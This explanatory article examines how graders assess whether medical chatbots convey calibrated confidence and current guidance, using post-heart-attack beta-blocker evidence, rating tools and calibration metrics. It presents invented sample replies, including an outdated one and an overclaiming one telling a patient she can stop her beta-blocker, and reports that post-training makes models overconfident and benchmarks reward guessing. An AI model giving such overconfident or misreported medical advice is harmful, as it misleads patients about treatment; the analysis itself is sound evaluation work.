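# Assessing whether medical language models convey calibrated uncertainty and current clinical knowledge, and why graders find it hard

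## What is assessed, and who does the grading

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own. Patients ask these chatbots about symptoms, test results and drugs, and clinicians use them, or products designed for medical work, to look things up. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) that more than 230 million people worldwide ask the chatbot health or wellness questions every week. That is the company's own count for one product, and "wellness" includes much besides illness.

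Many tests of medical language models score only whether an answer is right. Someone who plans to act on the answer also needs the model to sound as confident as its evidence warrants, point out when the clinical situation is ambiguous, and give current guidance. A human or automated grader then has to judge whether the answer meets these requirements, which is hard even for a common question with a large literature.

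### The beta-blocker question

Should a patient take a beta-blocker after a heart attack if the heart's pumping function is preserved? Beta-blockers slow the heart and weaken its contractions, so the heart muscle needs less oxygen. Cardiologists measure pumping function by the ejection fraction, the share of the left ventricle's blood that it pumps out with each beat. They call 50% or more preserved and 40 to 49% mildly reduced. Cardiologists agree that beta-blockers help patients below 40%.

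For decades, the standard advice was that everyone who survived a heart attack should take a beta-blocker. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to older trials. In one of them, 7.2% of patients on propranolol died, against 9.8% on placebo, and a pooled analysis from the late 1990s found a 23% reduction in deaths. Guidelines then recommended the drugs for life to every survivor who could tolerate them. But most of those trials came before high-dose statins and before cardiologists routinely reopened blocked arteries with balloons and stents. Patients now tend to keep more of their heart muscle, so they have less to gain from a beta-blocker.

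Three large randomised trials tested the old rule under modern care. In the table, a hazard ratio below 1 favours beta-blockers, and brackets show the 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Trial | Patients | Ejection fraction | Events counted | Result with and without a beta-blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | 5,020, nearly all in Sweden | 50% or more | Death, new heart attack | 7.9% and 8.3%; hazard ratio 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
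| REBOOT (2025) | 8,438 in Spain and Italy | Above 40% | Death, new heart attack, hospital admission for heart failure | 2.25 and 2.17 per 100 patient-years; hazard ratio 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK (2025) | 5,574 in Norway and Denmark | 40% or more | Death, new heart attack, heart failure, unplanned reopening of an artery, stroke, dangerous arrhythmia | 14.2% and 16.3%; hazard ratio 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |

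The Norwegian and Danish result differs from the others. Munkhaugen, Kristensen and Halvorsen (2025), in *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction in Patients without Heart Failure*, concluded that the drugs lowered the risk of "death or major adverse cardiovascular events". Most of the difference came from new heart attacks, which occurred in 5.0% of patients on beta-blockers and 6.7% of the others, while deaths barely differed, at 4.2% and 4.4%. For this reason, the editors of DynaMed, a point-of-care reference (a continually edited digest that clinicians consult while treating patients), objected to the wording of the abstract. EBSCO, its publisher, wrote that the therapy "did not reduce deaths".

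The reason the trials' results differ is itself a matter of opinion. One possible reason is that BETAMI-DANBLOCK counted a wider list of events. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* adds that BETAMI-DANBLOCK had more patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and that 10 to 30% fewer of its patients took the other protective drugs, so more risk remained for a beta-blocker to remove. The paper is a systematic review, which means a search by a stated method for all the research on a question, followed by an assessment of that research as a whole. These are explanations after the fact. Dose does not obviously explain the difference. According to Cosentino and colleagues, the Norwegian and Danish patients mostly took 50 mg of metoprolol, half the minimum in REDUCE-AMI, yet theirs was the trial that found a benefit.

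Pooling patients by ejection fraction removes much of the conflict. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) combined 17,801 patients from five trials, all with an ejection fraction of at least 50% and no other reason to take the drug. Death, heart attack or heart failure occurred in 8.1% of those on beta-blockers and 8.3% of those not taking them (hazard ratio 0.97, 0.87–1.07). A companion analysis of patients with an ejection fraction between 40 and 49% gave a hazard ratio of 0.75 (0.58–0.97), which suggests a benefit, but it included only 1,885 patients. Neither result fully settles the question, and the interval for patients at 50% or above still allows for anything from a 13% reduction in risk to a 7% increase.

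The evidence is also divided on stopping a beta-blocker, which is a separate question from starting one. In the ABYSS trial, patients who stopped after a median of nearly three years had somewhat more deaths, heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular hospital admissions than those who continued, and the investigators could not establish that stopping was no worse. A later trial, SMART-DECISION, did establish that stopping was no worse than continuing.

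Most doctors would look next at clinical guidelines, which are recommendations that a professional society or public body issues after reviewing the evidence. Cardiology societies give each recommendation a class, which expresses its strength. The American *2025 Acute Coronary Syndromes Management Guideline* (Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives its strongest class to starting an oral beta-blocker within 24 hours, regardless of ejection fraction, unless the patient has a contraindication. Rao and colleagues knew of REDUCE-AMI and wrote that the best duration "remains unclear" when pumping function is preserved. Separate American advice on long-term coronary disease includes a weak recommendation that doctors may reassess the need for the drug after a year.

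European advice is milder. Cosentino and colleagues report that the 2023 European guideline strongly recommends beta-blockers at an ejection fraction of 40% or less and only advises doctors to consider them above that. The 2026 European heart failure guideline extends the strong recommendation to patients with an ejection fraction below 50% who have early signs of heart disease, even without symptoms. Cosentino and colleagues write that no guideline had incorporated the REBOOT or BETAMI-DANBLOCK trials as of late September 2026.

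Some cardiologists think the delay has gone on long enough. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that guidelines should drop routine long-term use for patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or above and no other reason to take the drug. He was an investigator on REDUCE-AMI, so he is not neutral, but the pooled data support his argument. Cardiologists still disagreed at the end of August 2026, when a speaker from Madrid argued for the motion and one from Paris argued against it in the European Society of Cardiology's debate *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (2026).

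### Three answers to the same patient

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that she has had a heart attack, that her doctor was pleased with how well her heart still pumps, and that she would like to know whether to take a beta-blocker. Here are three invented replies. The lifelong answer is confident and superseded, meaning that it rests on advice that was once in force and that later advice has replaced or narrowed:

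> Yes. Everyone who has had a heart attack should take a beta-blocker for life. It lowers the risk of dying by about a quarter.

The overclaiming answer draws on recent research:

> No. Large trials in 2024 and 2025 proved that beta-blockers do nothing for patients like you, and cardiologists have stopped recommending them. If you are taking one, you can stop.

The conditional answer is longer and less satisfying to read:

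> As of December 2026, whether a beta-blocker helps depends on your ejection fraction, which your doctor can tell you. At 50% or more, if you have no other reason to take a beta-blocker, the combined results of five trials show no clear benefit. At 40 to 49%, one probably helps. The trials do not fully agree. Patients on beta-blockers had fewer heart attacks in a Danish and Norwegian study, but did no better in a larger Spanish and Italian one. American guidelines from 2025 still advise starting the drug in hospital and leave open how long to continue. If you already take one, it's best to talk to your doctor before stopping.

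The lifelong and overclaiming answers both express certainty, in opposite directions, about a question the evidence does not settle. Calibration is a property of many answers together (of all the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be right), so a grader cannot measure it from a single reply. A grader can judge whether the reply's certainty fits the evidence behind it. For example, "proved that beta-blockers do nothing" is too certain when the confidence interval extends to a 13% reduction in risk.

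Flagging ambiguity is a different skill, and the chatbot needs it twice in this case. First, the patient has not given her ejection fraction, and a doctor might be pleased with either 45% or 60%. This uncertainty is reducible because one number from her records would remove it. Second, the trials disagree, which is irreducible in the sense that the disagreement would remain even if the chatbot had her whole file. The conditional answer rightly treats the two differently, asking her to get the missing number and telling her that the research conflicts.

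Currency means that a recommendation is in force at a stated date, in a stated place, according to a stated authority. When authorities disagree, which one should count is a separate dispute. The lifelong answer's "everyone" and "for life" are out of date, but its "yes" still agrees with the American advice for the first day in hospital. The overclaiming answer relies on newer evidence but still is not current, because it misreports the guidelines. Neither the American nor the European society had withdrawn its advice on starting the drug.

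A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Adding "probably" to the lifelong answer would improve its tone, but the advice would still be out of date. A model that recited the 2025 American recommendation word for word would be current but would not tell the patient that cardiologists disagree about it.

The lifelong answer most likely comes from the text a model is trained on. Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) reports a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.1. All three trials in the table came out later. Without outside documents, such a model can draw on decades of advice in favour of beta-blockers but none of the evidence that challenged it. Developers try to fill the gap with retrieval, in which the system fetches documents from the web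 or a library and gives them to the model before it answers. This helps only if the documents still apply, and a search for beta-blockers after a heart attack will return many from the years when they were recommended for everyone.

### DISCERN, the JAMA benchmarks and QUEST

People who judged health information worried about dates and uncertainty long before chatbots. In a 1997 article about the early web in the medical journal *JAMA*, Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio proposed four minimum standards for a medical page: authorship, attribution of sources, disclosure of ownership and interests, and currency. Researchers still use these standards, known as the JAMA benchmarks. A page meets the currency standard if it shows when its owner posted and updated the content.

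DISCERN, a 16-item questionnaire that Charnock and colleagues published in 1999, goes further. Raters use it to judge written information about treatment choices, scoring each item from 1 to 5. One item is whether the reader can tell when the information dates from. Another is whether the text refers to areas of uncertainty, which the instructions explain as gaps in knowledge or differences of expert opinion. The instructions also warn raters about texts that imply a treatment works the same way for everyone. The lifelong answer would score badly on both items, and the conditional answer would score well.

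Both tools, however, test only whether a text displays its date, so a leaflet from 1999 passes if "1999" is printed clearly on the cover. DISCERN's developers chose this deliberately because they wanted a tool that laypeople could use without special knowledge. They stated that it does not measure scientific accuracy, which would require checking other sources. The overclaiming answer mentions 2024 and 2025, so a lenient rater might give it decent marks for its dates, but the date item would not expose its false statement about what cardiologists recommend.

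Tam and colleagues took up these concerns for language models in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare derived from literature review* (2024). They examined 142 studies in which people had rated the models' output, found that the methods varied widely, and proposed a common scheme called QUEST, named for its five headings: quality of information, understanding and reasoning, expression style and persona, safety and harm, and trust and confidence. Currency is listed under quality of information, next to accuracy and comprehensiveness, and it now concerns the content: raters judge whether the answer reflects up-to-date knowledge. Uncertainty is harder to place. The nearest item is self-awareness, under safety and harm, which covers whether the model recognises its own limits. The "confidence" in the last heading is how far users say they trust the answer,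 and the lifelong answer could as easily score high there because of its firm tone.

QUEST therefore requires much more of its raters than the older tools did. Anyone can check a page for a date, but to mark the lifelong answer down for currency, a rater has to know or find out that the advice has changed.

### Graders, answer keys and rubrics

The grader is often a physician, who may read the answer without preparation and rate it on a scale like those in QUEST. Increasingly, it is an automated judge, a second language model that receives the question, the answer and scoring instructions. Automated judges can score thousands of answers at a lower cost than any panel of doctors could. But they also have training cutoffs, and a judge trained on the same old textbooks as the model it grades may not flag "for life" as outdated.

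To make scoring more uniform, researchers usually give graders a reference, such as an answer key or a rubric. An answer key is a stored set of reference answers. Ahmed and colleagues store two for each question, the current correct answer and an outdated one, and an automated judge sorts each response into timely, superseded or unclear. A rubric is a list of written criteria that the grader marks as met or not met. For the beta-blocker question, the criteria might include asking for the ejection fraction and not telling the patient to stop the drug on her own. Rubrics suit answers like the conditional one, whose merits would be hard to capture in a single reference sentence.

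Answer keys and rubrics also reflect the guidance of the time when they were written. Under a 2015 key with "beta-blocker, indefinitely" as the correct response, the answer recommending lifelong treatment would pass and the conditional one would fail. A 2026 key can be wrong in the other direction. Ahmed and colleagues list routine beta-blockers after a heart attack with preserved ejection fraction among recommendations that were later "withdrawn or narrowed". "Narrowed" fairly describes the American advice on long-term use, but if the key were written as though that advice had been "withdrawn", the overclaiming answer would earn full marks.

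Adding graders does not necessarily make the scores more accurate. Two physicians who trained when every heart attack patient went home on a beta-blocker may both approve an answer that recommends taking the drug for life. Their scores would agree perfectly but would not be valid, because both would be wrong.

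## Calibration: when confidence matches the rate of being right

To check a model's calibration, researchers need many questions with known answers and a confidence for each answer the model gives. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in 100 medical answers, of which 72 are right, and 60% confidence in another 100, of which 58 are right. The 60% figure is nearly correct, but the 90% figure is so high that a doctor who relied on it would expect 10 errors and get 28.

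Accuracy is the share of right answers, here 130 of 200 or 65%, regardless of confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, describe two models with the same accuracy. One is highly confident in its errors, while the other becomes less confident when it is about to be wrong. Only the second model can help a doctor choose which cases to recheck.

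### Three ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen of them, measure the gap in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. In the example, the gaps are 0.18 and 0.02 and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10.

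The Brier score needs no bins. It squares the distance between each confidence and what happened, then takes the average:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The confidence in answer i is cᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The example's Brier score is 0.239. Lower is better, and a model whose confidence was always 50% would score 0.25. Some researchers sum the squared errors over every answer option, which gives scores of up to 2, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

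The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example's AUROC is 0.58.

Suppose the model gives the same 200 answers but reports 65% confidence, its average accuracy, every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this model is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all get the same score. The score therefore can't help a reader tell which answers are right.

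| Confidence reported for the same 200 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for one half, 60% for the other | 0.10 | 0.239 | 0.58 |
| 65% for all of them | 0 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 72% for one half, 58% for the other | 0 | 0.223 | 0.58 |

The Brier score is slightly better for the uninformative 65% than for the original figures, because it heavily penalizes the original model's 28 confident errors. Correcting the confidence afterwards (last row) makes the calibration perfect but doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order.

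A real model can come close to the constant model. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Jais, a model built for Arabic, on 4,927 Arabic exam questions. It answered 31% correctly, with an ECE of 0.309. Mariya then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a single number to make extreme probabilities more moderate, and the ECE fell to 0.042. But the model's confidence was now around 30% on nearly every question, close to its average accuracy, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, did better on English questions, with an AUROC of 0.73. Keeping only the most confident fifth of its answers cut the error rate from 44% to 10%. Such selection depends on discrimination, which a low ECE does not guarantee.

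Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found the same limit with questions about medical images. On closed questions, such as those with a yes or no answer, a correction called Platt scaling reduced the average ECE of the mid-sized models they tested from 0.243 to 0.038 but did not change the AUROC.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) let each model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any chatbot, and a patient can understand the result. However, the score is itself generated text, and models tend to generate the same few high numbers. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*,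 Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) tested 48 models on 300 board-style questions. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%, yet every model's average confidence was between 8.0 and 9.6 out of 10. In the models they examined by question difficulty, confidence stayed high as the questions got harder and accuracy fell.

Researchers can instead read a confidence from the model's calculations. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in option B. This confidence can be just as inflated. Qwen2.5-7B gave its chosen option a probability above 99% on 69% of the English questions, but was right on only 66% of those. The measured confidence also depends on small details of format. Jais often answered with an Arabic letter,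 so when Mariya counted only Latin letters, the count missed about half of the probability.

Token probabilities are harder to use with longer answers because each one applies to the next piece of text, not to the diagnosis. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a form of drug poisoning. The term takes five tokens. The model gave the first, "Ant", a very low probability, but the rest were easy to predict from it, so the average probability was 75%. Many companies also do not give outsiders full access to these probabilities.

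Repeated sampling does not need this access. The researcher asks the same question perhaps 10 or 20 times and measures how often the answers agree. For free text, a refinement called semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Sampling takes many times more computation than a single answer, and it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever, who might have flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model trained on a lot of text about flu may answer "flu" in almost every sample, and so appear certain even though the symptom does not justify it.

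*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of confidence and found none that was best for every model. The study ran 94 multiple-choice cases 20 times on each of four models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the first stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, against 0.79 for agreement, the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The two measures were almost equal for GPT-5 (0.72 for stated confidence and 0.74 for agreement), and stated confidence was slightly better for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.71 and 0.67). A score that combined the two did best for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. With 94 cases the margins of error are wide, and the only clear difference is between Gemini's stated confidence and its agreement.

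### What the medical tests found

Boie and colleagues tested six commercial models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions from India. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models on 1,373 questions from MetaMedQA, which includes some questions with no correct option or no knowable answer. Researchers using MetaMedQA had earlier argued that language models lack the self-knowledge needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a smaller test with 108 diagnostic questions. The table shows some of these results alongside one from the gastroenterology study. All the confidence figures are numbers the models output when prompted for them.

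| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 300, gastroenterology | 82% | 92% | 0.100 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 2,000, MedMCQA | 86% | – | 0.127 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2,000, MedMCQA | 90% | – | 0.094 | – |
| GPT-5 | 2,000, MedMCQA | 91% | – | 0.063 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,000, MedMCQA | 89% | – | 0.060 | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1,373, MetaMedQA | 56% | 80% | 0.276 | 0.58 |
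| GPT-5.5 | 1,373, MetaMedQA | 85% | 91% | 0.062 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 108, diagnosis | 94% | 78% | 0.151 | 0.88 |

Newer models have lower calibration errors, but this may not mean that their confidence reflects their limits better. Naderi and colleagues suspected that calibration improves mainly because accuracy rises towards confidence that was always high. The two rows for GPT-4.1-nano show how this can happen. Its average confidence was about the same on both sets of questions, yet it was underconfident on the easy set and badly overconfident on the hard one. ECE therefore depends on both the model and the questions, and a good result on exam questions may not carry over to harder cases.

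GPT-5.5's AUROC of 0.82 is more encouraging, because higher accuracy alone would not produce it. The model tended to be more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, but its average confidence in wrong answers was still high. Results also vary within the same generation of models. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5's confidence had no significant correlation with its accuracy.

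GPT-5.5 is the newest model in the table, but companies have since released newer ones. Outside medicine, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, similar to the better medical results. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

An average can also hide large differences between fields of medicine. In the MedMCQA test, the mean ECE across models ran from 0.041 for questions on skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty and had only 100 questions per specialty. With that few questions, a perfectly calibrated model that reported 90% confidence on every question would still show a gap of about 0.02 by chance. A gap of that size is too small to explain the whole difference, but it makes the exact ranking of specialties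 unreliable.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) examined ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, measuring confidence mainly by semantic entropy over ten samples. Models that did well on one of accuracy, calibration and discrimination often did worse on another. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best discrimination (AUROC) in obstetrics and gynaecology, but it answered only about half of those questions correctly and its overall calibration was among the worst. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model at about 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, at about 85%, was better calibrated. Results also varied by type of question. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, was the most accurate on questions about procedures and operations but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. A hospital that chose a model on accuracy alone could easily pick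 one whose confidence is misleading for its intended use.

### Confidence during a consultation

Exam questions supply all the facts at once, whereas a patient usually reveals them a few at a time. Ren and colleagues therefore presented 583 cases, either doctor–patient dialogues or written reports, at six levels of information, from a single exchange or sentence up to the full case. At each level, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 had to diagnose the patient without a list of options. The researchers then tested 27 ways of measuring confidence, though only 11 work on a closed model like GPT-4.1.

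Accuracy rose steadily with more information, so a good measure of confidence should rise too. Asking GPT-4.1 to state its confidence as a number worked very well, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 between confidence and accuracy on all three datasets. Other methods were inconsistent. For GPT-4.1, the share of sampled answers that agreed had a correlation with accuracy of 0.83 on one dataset and 0.11 on another. For Llama 3.1, the correlation for a common measure based on token probabilities ranged from 0.43 to 0.98.

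These correlations are limited evidence of calibration. Each is based on six points, one per level of information, and a correlation doesn't measure whether confidence is too high. If a model's confidence rose from 80% to 95% while its accuracy rose from 10% to 50%, the correlation would be close to 1, even though the model was badly overconfident throughout. Stated confidence was also poor at separating right from wrong diagnoses on the licensing exam cases. Agreement between samples did best there.

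The researchers' own method, MedConf, checks the evidence for a diagnosis by looking up the disease's typical symptoms and sorting them into those the patient has mentioned, has not mentioned or has contradicted. A patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever might have appendicitis, but several decisive signs are still unknown, so the confidence is only 30 out of 100. This uncertainty is reducible because the patient can supply the missing information, so the low score prompts the chatbot to ask another question. On one dataset with Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other 27 methods.

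### Why training can raise confidence along with accuracy

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pre-training teaches a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Post-training then uses example conversations and ratings of answers to turn the base model into an assistant. Base models are often fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training tends to make their calibration worse.

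*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that post-training can worsen calibration. It compares six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The increase in ECE ranged from 2 points for the largest Llama model (6 to 8) to 32 points for the smallest Gemma model (6 to 38). Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points on average. These figures come from token probabilities, but the pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage.

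They also found that a model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. When the same answer appeared in the user's message instead, the model's confidence was 16 to 27 points lower on average, depending on the method. This suggests that showing the model its answer as if the user had proposed it is an easy way to get a less inflated confidence estimate.

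The effect has at least two plausible causes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research finding that reward models, the programs that score answers during post-training, often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who wants a high score has a strong incentive to train a model to guess.

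Not all post-training has this effect. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that further training on example answers restored the calibration of a small Qwen model, while reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, improved its accuracy but not its discrimination.

The evidence is mixed on whether medical training improves calibration. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version of the same model with extra medical training, on 1,552 questions from Spain's residency exam. MedGemma was less overconfident but also less accurate, and its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports worse calibration for a medical image model than for a general one, with average ECEs of 44% and 28%. The Spanish comparison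 is the better test because those two models differ in much more than their medical training.

### Questions without a settled answer

Every measure so far depends on an answer key, but the beta-blocker question has no settled answer. Suppose a model answers "no" with 70% confidence when asked whether a patient with a preserved ejection fraction should start the drug after a heart attack. If the key is based on the pooled trials, the answer is right and adds 0.09 to the sum behind the Brier score, but if the key is based on the 2025 American guideline, it is wrong and adds 0.49.

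When experts disagree, a model that reflects their disagreement can look worse calibrated than one that ignores it. For example, specialists might split 60% to 40% between two answers on each of 100 questions, with the answer key recording the majority view. A model that always gives the majority answer with 60% confidence, to reflect the split, would be marked right on all 100 and have an ECE of 0.40. A model that gives the same answers with 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0. The second model scores better because the key leaves out the disagreement. Boie and colleagues suggest that ambiguous answers may be one reason for the poor results in social and preventive medicine. If so, part of the apparent overconfidence in that field comes from the key.

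One alternative is to compare a model's confidence with experts' confidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) does this with 318 cases that three dermatologists had also assessed. The models' confidence averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and barely varied from case to case. It correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.05 to 0.18), so a clinic that referred only a model's low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss many that dermatologists find difficult.

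A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, and even 20 answers show little. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will still get 18 or more right in about one in five sets of 20.

Free text makes the problem harder still. The conditional answer to the heart attack patient contains several claims about trials, guidelines and what to do next, some of which could be right and others wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) calls calibration in such settings "a fundamentally harder problem" than in multiple choice, and Byun and colleagues found that models were more overconfident on open-ended questions about images than on closed ones. A grader would have to split the reply into separate claims and find a confidence for each, but the reply contains only phrases such as "probably helps" and "no clear benefit", with no confidence figures.

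## Uncertainty in words: hedges, disclaimers and misleading certainty

When a model gives no confidence figures, patients and graders have to judge the certainty of its medical advice from the wording. Both look for hedges, words or phrases such as "may" or "the evidence is mixed" that lower the certainty of a claim. Some hedges help the reader much more than others. Suppose the heart attack patient has now told the chatbot that her ejection fraction is 60%. These invented replies show four ways of wording the answer.

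| Kind of wording | Example | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|
| Specific hedge | "At 60%, a beta-blocker probably makes little difference to your risk of death, heart attack or heart failure, though the trials leave room for a small benefit or a small harm." | Which claim is uncertain, and why |
| Blanket disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a doctor. Please consult a healthcare professional." | Nothing about beta-blockers |
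| Overclaim | "Studies have proved that you don't need a beta-blocker." | More than the trials established |
| Excessive hedging | "Beta-blockers may help some patients and might not help others, and the benefits could depend on various factors." | Nothing she can act on |

A grader who counted hedging words would rank these replies in the wrong order. The excessive hedging uses "may", "might" and "could", but would be true of almost any drug. The specific hedge relies mainly on one "probably" and still gives her a usable answer. The blanket disclaimer could follow any of the other replies, including the overclaim, without changing what they assert. But advice to see a doctor can be specific, for instance if the chatbot tells her to ask whether an irregular heartbeat is another reason to take the drug.

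### What readers understand by "rare" and "likely"

Even a well-placed hedge is hard to score, because people attach different probabilities to the same word. European drug labels give some of these words fixed meanings. A "common" side effect affects 1 to 10 people in 100, and a "rare" one affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. But patients read these words very differently. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of 33 studies, found that the average interpretation ranged across studies from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common".

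An older meta-analysis, *Words or numbers?*, found that people who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read a number. For "rare", the difference was about 10 points. A doctor who calls a side effect rare in the official sense may therefore frighten a patient out of taking a useful drug. Numbers don't fully solve the problem, because only 9% to 50% of the people who read them, depending on the study, gave the correct probability afterwards.

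Readers also disagree about what "likely" means. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may take it to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Each person interprets such words fairly consistently, but context also has an effect, including how common they think the event is. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviewed experiments with a standard table that converts words to percentages, and readers who had the table in front of them were only slightly more consistent. They also tended to read words for high probabilities as too low and words for low probabilities as too high.

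Two graders who agree completely about the beta-blocker trials can still disagree about whether "probably" is the right word if one reads it as 55% and the other as 85%. A rubric that states the probability range for each word could make graders more consistent, but it would not change what the patient understands.

### How hedges affect readers

The most direct evidence comes from *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing but presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. One group saw them without hedges, while two other groups saw a hedge at the start of a randomly chosen half. A fourth group saw no AI answers.

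| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but…" on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but…" on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge raised overall accuracy by about nine points. The impersonal one had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. On questions the AI answered wrongly, people who saw either hedge still did much worse than people who had never seen the AI's answers.

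The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong, and they helped only by making people more cautious. That caution lowered accuracy when the AI was right. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, participants answered 94.8% of questions correctly when the AI was right and unhedged, but 83.1% when it was right and hedged. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right nine times in ten, random hedges would lower their accuracy by about 9 percentage points on the hedged questions. An accurate model therefore needs to hedge when it is likely to be wrong.

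The two hedges also suggested different reasons for the uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues asked why the system had expressed doubt, 21% of those who had seen "I'm not sure" blamed the AI's limits, compared with 7% of those who had seen "It's not clear". The second group more often thought that the question was hard or that the sources conflicted. For the beta-blocker question, "I'm not sure" would therefore make an unsettled medical question look like a gap in the chatbot's knowledge.

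First-person doubt also lowered people's average willingness to use the system again, from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. One participant found the system "very non-committal" and did not trust it. A company that wants users to return has a reason to remove such hedges even if they improve decisions.

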